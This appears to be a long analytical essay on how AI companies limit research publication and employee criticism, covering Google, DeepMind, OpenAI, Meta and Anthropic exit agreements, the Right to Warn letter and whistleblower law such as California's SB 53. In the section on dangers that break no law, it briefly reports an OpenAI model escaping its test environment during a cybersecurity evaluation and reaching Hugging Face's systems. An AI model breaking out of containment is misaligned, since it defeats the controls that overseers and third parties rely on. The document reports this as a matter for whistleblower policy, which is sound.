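Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said on the company's behalf that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that late submissions were common and that reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not gaps in the literature. If they were right, Google selectively enforced a real rule against a paper it had other reasons to dislike. The conference's reviewers accepted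 the paper, which appeared in March 2021 with Gebru listed under her own name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

By then Google had dismissed Mitchell too, in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had been searching her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

In December 2020, the journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

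In February 2021, Dave and Dastin reported a researcher's complaint that Google's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper on how language models can leak personal data. Google replied that it had no problem with the subject and that its lawyers had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That may explain some of the edits, but "concerns" is not a legal term. Google promised a clearer procedure by mid-year, with a questionnaire to sort projects by risk and no extra vetting for most papers.

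Google failed to suppress Gebru's paper, and the attempt made it far more famous. The consultation before research starts is more worrying, because a researcher who has to discuss a project with public relations staff first may well choose an easier one.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in 2023 and made the combined laboratory responsible for Gemini, its main family of models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals.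 The embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI.

Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's competitors built products on it without paying Google. After that, a six-month head start seems a modest request, even though it slows other scientists down.

Blocking papers to protect the company's image is harder to justify. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. That information would have helped customers and given competitors very little, since they can test Gemini themselves. The same researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that work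 would have made Google look better, so concern for its image cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid trading public accusations with a rival, but the public did not get the information in either case.

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research outside the company. The reply does not address the claim about papers that reflected badly on Gemini. But most of the scientists who made that claim were anonymous, and none of the papers they described is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind had a better reason for refusing them.

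The laboratory has since lost many researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

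Scientists may have left to publish, but this is weak evidence that they did. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The most common destination was Anthropic, which has never published nearly as much as DeepMind.

Changes in what DeepMind asked people to work on may have mattered more. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Within about a year, DeepMind reportedly reassigned most of the people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its celebrated system for predicting protein structures, some of them to Gemini. Aghion and colleagues would have predicted roughly this once language models became so valuable, and it happened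 at one of the two companies they had named for leaving scientists alone.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed day-to-day control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. This autonomy belongs to DeepMind's managers, and individual scientists may have no more of it than before.

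### OpenAI's economists

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that the limits had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists on his team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

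Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, resigned in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which cites a Wired investigation. At least one other member of the team had also left. Wired's four sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects. According to Gizmodo, this research included data on the jobs AI might replace.

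OpenAI told Wired that it had only expanded the economics team's scope (CleanTechnica, 2025). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world also has to take responsibility for the outcome and build solutions. His argument is a sensible reason to publish a remedy alongside a worrying finding, but it doesn't justify holding the finding back until a remedy exists, because governments and workers might act on it sooner than OpenAI could.

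Cunningham's message is good evidence of how the work felt to him. OpenAI did publish research he co-wrote on how people use ChatGPT, so it had not stopped all his papers. Nobody has named a study that OpenAI blocked, or said what it found. OpenAI may have refused finished papers, or its economists may have learned which proposals would not succeed. Either would explain the complaints, and OpenAI could have expanded the team's scope in both cases.

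Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a programme for outside economists, some of whom join the team part-time to lead their own work. The first include Annie Liang, an associate professor at Northwestern University. If OpenAI refuses a paper, she could leave and still have her university job, but she could not take OpenAI's data with her.

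### Meta's research on young users

Meta's researchers studied harm to teenagers, and the dispute is over how the company handled the results. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta, then called Facebook, had told the public much less about its findings.

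The company replied that the newspaper had misread the research. The one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had problems with body image, not to all teenage girls, and some of the research relied on answers from only 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 problems covered by one survey, such as loneliness, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. These corrections are fair, and the surveys could not show that Instagram caused anything. But Meta made the corrections only after a leak. If it had published the studies itself, outside psychologists could have pointed out the same limits and run better studies.

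In court filings that became public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta described Project Mercury, Meta's 2020 experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and internally blamed negative press coverage for influencing the participants. Some of its researchers thought the finding was valid. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

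The flaw may be real. People who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so, and they may report feeling better if they have read that Facebook is bad for them. But the election project with outside academics also paid people to leave Facebook, and in 2025 those academics reported a small improvement in emotional state. They faced the same problem and published anyway, because they, not Meta, had the final say over the paper.

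In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, testified that a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager in Germany said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta said the allegations used a few examples to construct a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on subjects including young people's safety. That figure does not show whether Meta deleted research material, and it would be more useful to know how many proposals the company had refused and how many of the approved studies it had published.

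### Counting what companies publish

Leaks and resignations show individual cases, probably the most dramatic ones. Researchers have counted papers to find broader patterns. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. When several institutions shared a paper, each got credit in proportion to how many of the authors worked there.

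Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output. Only about eight of these were about misinformation and six about effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

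Universities did little better, with 217 papers, or 6% of their output. They have no chatbot to protect, so suppression cannot be the main reason for the low numbers. A more likely reason is that university researchers cannot see how people use the products, as Strauss and colleagues emphasise.

Companies wrote 24 papers on accuracy, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Universities wrote 28, although they wrote more than twice as many papers overall. Without the accuracy papers, the companies' share falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction that commercial incentives would predict, since a more accurate model is easier to sell and a less addictive one may not be.

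Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall than universities did, 16% against 12%. They concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics partly to commercial motives and partly to a preoccupation with human extinction. That preoccupation could have this effect without any pressure from managers, because researchers who fear extinction would choose to work on alignment anyway.

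The method probably understates what companies disclose. The search misses papers on emotional dependence that use none of the listed words. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, and did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team looked at all 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than $1 billion, and counted the papers on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许悦 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers.

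Ioannidis did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now put their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argues that the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to check the work. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says one reason companies don't publish is that they gain little commercially by disclosing a technical advance, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. A start-up that publishes nothing may therefore be protecting its methods rather than hiding embarrassing results.

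None of these counts can measure suppression, because they include only papers that were published. Suppose two companies each publish four studies of how chatbots affect lonely people, but one ran only those four, while the other ran twelve and shelved the eight with the worst results. The two companies look identical in the data. So do a company that forbade research on the subject and one where nobody thought of it.

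Trends are also hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in the number of Google DeepMind papers between 2023 and 2024. Secrecy could have caused it, but so could moving scientists to Gemini, which would have left them less time to write.

To measure suppression, an outsider would need the company's list of proposed studies and submitted drafts, with the date, outcome and reason for each decision. Google's and DeepMind's review systems presumably hold much of this already for drafts. A company could publish how many papers researchers submitted each year, how many it refused and why, and how long the rest waited, without revealing trade secrets. These totals would omit the studies that researchers were afraid to propose, so an outsider would have to ask the researchers about those.

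## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

Researchers who dropped a study, or were afraid to propose one, can tell outsiders why only if their contracts allow it. Those contracts also cover what they say at home, to journalists and after they leave the company.

A confidentiality agreement covers flattering and unflattering facts alike, so an engineer barred from disclosing a model's training data may not disclose it even to praise the model. Companies have good reasons to want such agreements, since they can show staff their code, security weaknesses and customers' messages only if staff keep them private.

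A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even by citing facts that everyone knows. A former employee bound by one could praise a published safety report but not call it weak. Because the clause restricts only negative conclusions, nobody bound by it can offer independent critique of the company. The clause does serve a real interest when an employee leaves after a dispute. Without it, she can tell her side in public, while the company may be unable to answer without discussing her performance or risking a lawsuit. Both may want to end the argument, and the company usually pays for the promise with severance money it does not otherwise owe.

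Some companies have gone further and made vested equity, which employees have already earned, depend on their silence. It is hard to think of a legitimate interest that requires this. Companies withhold unvested equity to keep staff from leaving, but that reason does not apply to equity that has already vested. A company may also want departing staff to give up legal claims against it, but it can offer severance in exchange, and it can sue anyone who steals its secrets.

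Confidentiality agreements can also be too broad. One that covers everything the company has not published bars nearly all informed criticism. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that courts could enforce these agreements more narrowly without exposing companies' most valuable information, because other laws largely protect it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

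On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the lifelong ban was in place by 2017 and that people who signed took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

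The secrecy also misled outsiders. When a former employee praised OpenAI or stayed silent about it, outsiders could not know that a contract might forbid criticism.

Piper's second Vox article (2024) drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's termination letter told departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when employees asked for another week or two to review them. People who signed the non-disparagement agreement received only the equity they already had. An employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

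One man refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. He might have had to wait years for another way to sell, though OpenAI could truthfully have said it had taken nothing from him.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But he had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed. Jason Kwon, who had signed the termination letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature does not prove that he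 knew about the provision, since executives do sign papers they have not read closely, but an employee with seven days to decide faced the same terms whether he knew or not.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. According to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the change freed most former employees. Mutual clauses probably come from individually negotiated exits, so the exception may cover some of the senior people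 who know most.

Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let critics sell their shares. A spokesperson told her only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in 2024 without signing a non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. When simeon_c, a LessWrong user, suggested that donors reward him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity had made up at least 85% or so of his family's wealth. He was not sure the sacrifice was worth it and did not yet know what he wanted to say, but he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later. He was still bound by the confidentiality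 he had promised when he joined.

OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who had not signed, so by its terms he could keep his equity. He could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. According to Piper, most former employees gave in and signed.

A non-disparagement clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Suppose a former employee who has signed one holds $2 million of vested equity and sees a 5% chance that the company will cancel it if she publishes a critical essay. Her expected loss from publishing is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, so she will stay silent unless publishing is worth more than that to her. The public might gain far more from the essay, but she would receive almost none of that gain.

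For most people, a 5% risk of losing $2 million is worse than a certain loss of $100,000, because losing nearly everything is more than 20 times as bad as losing $100,000. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of the wealth of an employee's family, the same share as in Kokotajlo's case, so the family has about $2.35 million in total. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, the 5% risk is as bad as the certain loss of 1 − 0.15^0.05, or about 9%, of the family's wealth, which is roughly $213,000.

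If 100 former employees are in her position and none values speaking that highly, all of them will stay silent. The company will never need to enforce the clause and can truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's shares, but this is poor evidence that it wouldn't take them. When people stay silent because they fear punishment, even though nobody has punished them, this is called a chilling effect. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the risk OpenAI's former employees thought they faced.

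A binding promise not to touch vested equity would bring *p* close to zero. A stock-market listing would also help, because employees could sell their shares and the company would have much less to threaten. Until the researcher sells, though, criticism may cost her money even without a clause, because she loses $20,000 if her essay lowers the share price by 1%.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

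On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

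1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

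A company could grant the first and third requests while keeping ordinary confidentiality agreements. The fourth goes much further, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the other processes had failed and then publish confidential facts. The signatories accepted that employees should not reveal more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one. A company could still object that anyone who loses an internal argument will think the process failed. An agreed test for failure, such as no answer within 60 days, would partly address that objection.

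Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), found the accusations short on detail. In the accompanying New York Times story, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. This is plausible, because although OpenAI had by then promised to release most former employees from non-disparagement, they were still bound by confidentiality. The signatories may instead have had general worries and few damning facts, and outsiders cannot tell which while the agreements remain in force.

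According to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 July. They referred to a formal complaint and asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* describes the main allegations, that OpenAI had made employees give up whistleblower rewards and get its permission before reporting problems to the authorities. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC.

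If these allegations are true, the terms were in one respect worse than a ban on public criticism, because they obstructed the officials responsible for checking the company. A company can protect its trade secrets from competitors without doing that. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. In August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities.

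### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, but with much less money at stake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He wrote that Anthropic would not enforce old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

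McCandlish added that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this last point. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this, replying that the agreements he had seen plainly barred people from ever mentioning the clause.

Neel Nanda, who signed the Right to Warn letter as a Google DeepMind employee, had signed one of Anthropic's agreements when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* quotes its terms. Both sides had to keep the agreement's existence confidential, which supports Habryka's account. Neither could make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so a true remark could break the agreement if it was disparaging. The agreement made exceptions for disclosures protected by British law and for reports to police and regulators.

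Nanda faced no threat like the one at OpenAI. He had no equity to lose, he received cash for signing, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. Yet he later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing. A fairly small severance payment can be enough to get someone to agree to stay silent if they do not expect to have anything critical to say.

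When Anthropic released Nanda from his non-disparagement clause in 2024, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company but worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward. The clause had kept him from making this well-informed and fairly mild criticism publicly for two years.

OpenAI's release made an exception for mutual clauses, and Nanda's clause was mutual, so someone with his contract would have remained bound. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would keep honouring its side of such agreements but would not enforce the employee's side against safety concerns. Anthropic's rule is better for the public than OpenAI's and places little burden on the company.

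### What departing employees sign in 2026

Anthropic now promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing severe risks from its models, that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns in public and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise is narrower than the Right to Warn letter, which lists entrenched inequality and misinformation among the risks of AI. An economist who said that Anthropic had buried a finding about jobs might not be raising a "safety concern". Anthropic can also change the policy, although it promises to publish any changes by the date they take effect.

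OpenAI's clearest public statement on non-disparagement is still its 2024 promise to drop such clauses from its standard exit agreements. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, but it is a workplace policy, and people who negotiate their own exits may still agree to stricter terms.

Much less is known about the other large developers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reported in 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish even their whistleblowing policies. Their current exit agreements do not appear to be public either. OpenAI published its own whistleblowing policy only after the press revealed its non-disparagement clauses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*. Any of these companies could publish a blank copy of its exit agreement with almost no downside,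 since a standard form need not contain technical secrets.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on how non-disclosure agreements affect speech comes from outside AI. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois prohibited employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies the laws' effects using millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. It compares industries where the agreements are common with those where they are rarer, since the laws should matter more where more workers had signed.

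Reviews became more negative, particularly in industries where the agreements were common. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's employer, reports that average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more about the drawbacks of their jobs but no more about the advantages, which suggests they had been holding back complaints. They also hid their identities less often. In a 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues also found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose.

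These results make it likely that AI researchers hold back true and unflattering information because of agreements they have signed, but they do not show how much. The laws covered unlawful conduct, and most criticism of AI is not about unlawful conduct. Sockin and colleagues note that the states also strengthened protection against retaliation at the same time, so narrower contracts may explain only part of the change. The study treats non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms together, so it cannot separate their effects.

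The effect could be larger at AI companies, because a researcher who describes one unpublished experiment may identify herself to everyone who worked on it, while a Glassdoor reviewer can stay anonymous among thousands of colleagues. But AI researchers with several job offers may fear their former employers less than most workers do.

Critics of AI companies often go to journalists. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that news coverage of firms increased and became more negative after states weakened non-disclosure agreements that covered misconduct. The increase was concentrated among firms with many employees and high media visibility. Frontier developers are visible, but some have far fewer staff than a typical large company. Firms may also behave better when staff can talk. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues,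 *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026), reports that workplace safety improved after states limited the agreements.

Equity may discourage criticism even when no clause forbids it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price and so become more valuable as the share price rises. According to Fortune (2017), the sample was 663 firms that faced litigation for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and they issued 14% more options during the alleged misreporting. Call and colleagues compared these firms' grants to ordinary employees with grants at similar firms and with their own grants in other years. Misreporting firms that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

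Sloan (2016), in a discussion published with the paper, called this evidence largely circumstantial and in some respects puzzling. The pattern could have an innocent explanation, since options are an attractive way to pay people when the share price is rising, and misreporting often inflates the price. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed.

AI companies grant large amounts of equity to recruit people, so a large grant is not evidence that a company wants to buy silence. Employees still have the same conflict of interest, but its strength depends on what they want to say. Exposing a fraud nearly always lowers the share price, but warning that AI could become dangerously powerful may not, and some people took Hubinger's warning for marketing. Equity probably discourages such warnings less than it discourages reports that a product is harmful or does not work. Jacob Coxon, who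 left Anthropic before any of his equity there had vested, told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a safety researcher finds a prompt that makes a released model give useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the company leaves the problem unfixed for three months. Her confidentiality agreement should cover the prompt, because publishing it would help attackers, but it should leave her free to say that the safeguard fails and that the company has known for three months. A non-disparagement clause would forbid her from telling the public this, which it needs to know, but would not stop her from publishing the prompt, because she could do that without criticising anyone.

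Even the bare statement carries some risk, because it tells attackers there is a weakness to look for. Security researchers who find faults in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The same practice would work here if the company can repair the model. When the researcher writes about the fault, she could state her conclusion, say what she has left out, and explain why. Anthropic's policy on its own risk reports is similar. When Anthropic removes material from the public version, for example to protect public safety or trade secrets, it promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

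Criticism that depends on confidential facts is harder to make. Suppose a company has publicly promised to test every model for hacking ability before release, and a researcher knows that it skipped the test for its newest model. That fact is confidential, and it is her whole criticism. If she leaves it out, she can say only that she has lost faith in the company's safety process, and nobody can check whether she is right.

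A better contract would solve much of this problem. It would list what is secret, such as code, model parameters, customers' data and product plans, and would exclude facts about whether the company kept its public promises. If a company announces when one model passes a test, it cannot plausibly claim as a trade secret the fact that another model failed the test or was never given it. The company might fairly object that the researcher could be mistaken, perhaps because a different team ran the test. That is a good reason for her to ask internally first, but the company could also easily rebut a false accusation by publishing the test.

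Sometimes a researcher cannot support her criticism without revealing a company secret. If she believes that a new training method teaches models to hide their intentions, any explanation detailed enough to convince other experts might also let competitors copy the method. As with evidence that is dangerous to publish, she would have to share the explanation with an outside judge in confidence, and the public would have to rely on that judge.

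The wording of a confidentiality agreement matters even when the facts are not secret. In the LessWrong discussion about Kokotajlo, one participant had signed at least three OpenAI confidentiality agreements, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He thought such agreements were reasonable because he could still discuss what he had learned from other sources. Another replied that people who sign them are often so unsure what they may legally say that they say almost nothing about the company. Both could be right, since an agreement about one event is much easier to interpret than one about years of full-time work. A former employee bears the legal risk of misjudging what she may say, so a vague agreement can suppress criticism that a court would have allowed.

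## What the law protects

An employee can lawfully make some disclosures no matter what she has signed. A protected disclosure is one that the law forbids her employer to punish her for making. Most whistleblower laws are meant to expose crime, fraud and unsafe workplaces, so a researcher who wants to criticise an AI company often has to fit her criticism into a law meant for other problems. A few newer laws and bills deal with AI directly.

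### The parts of a protected disclosure

Suppose a tester at a frontier developer finds that a new model gives useful help to someone making a nerve agent, and the company plans to release it anyway. Nearly every whistleblower law covers her if she is an ordinary employee, but many don't cover contractors, whom developers often use for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). The law also protects only certain kinds of reports, and in most American states she must be reporting a violation of law.

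Most of these laws require a researcher to have a reasonable belief, not proof. This means roughly that someone with her training and information could honestly have reached the same conclusion. She keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong, but an unsupported hunch would probably not qualify.

She also has to tell the right person, usually a manager, a regulator or the police. If she gives the same facts to a journalist, she usually loses her protection, even if they are true. If she meets all these conditions and the company dismisses her, she can seek reinstatement, lost pay and damages, but she first has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

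### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute matters more than most because many frontier developers are based there, but it protects only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that novel AI risks often involve no clear violation of the law.

In a recent example from Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI was breaking, since running a risky test in a poorly secured environment is not obviously illegal. She might have had a better case after the break-in, but by then it was too late to prevent it.

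Requiring a violation has some advantages. Judges know how to decide whether conduct was illegal, and officials who receive such a report have the power to act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, so a protected warning about a lawful danger might lead to no action. But this is a better reason to give some official the power to act than to let companies punish employees for the warning. Lawmakers also need these warnings, because they can hardly ban a danger they have not heard about.

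The main alternative comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers US federal employees. It protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no law. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and her agency dismissed her. A federal appeals court hearing her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She got her job back in 2011. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

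A tester who reports that a model going on sale on Monday gave working instructions for a nerve agent in 14 of 20 attempts would probably meet this test. Evan Hubinger's warning about human extinction might not, because nobody can say when or how the harm would happen. The test therefore favours people who have measured something over people who worry about where the technology is going, even though those worries may be right.

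### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, is the first state law specifically protecting whistleblowers who work at frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about such risks.

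These duties matter to whistleblowers because a company that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law. Any employee can report such a violation to a government agency under the general statute. LawAI notes that the law for the first time protects employees who correct a company's statements about its safety framework, but only if they tell the authorities or someone inside the company.

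When a danger breaks no law, only "covered employees" have protection for reporting it. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the definitions reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, such incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. LawAI thinks the term "covered employees" could include only a few members of the safety team or a large part of the staff, since anyone in information security helps to prevent the theft of a model. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

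The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

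The tester with the nerve agent result would probably qualify if she could foresee more than 50 casualties. She would have more trouble qualifying if the likely result was a poisoning that killed ten people. This provision would not protect a colleague who found that a chatbot's bad medical advice was likely to kill hundreds of people one at a time, because the deaths would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed causes. LawAI adds that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any size if a human directs them.

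*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Early drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and says the law lacks proper remedies.

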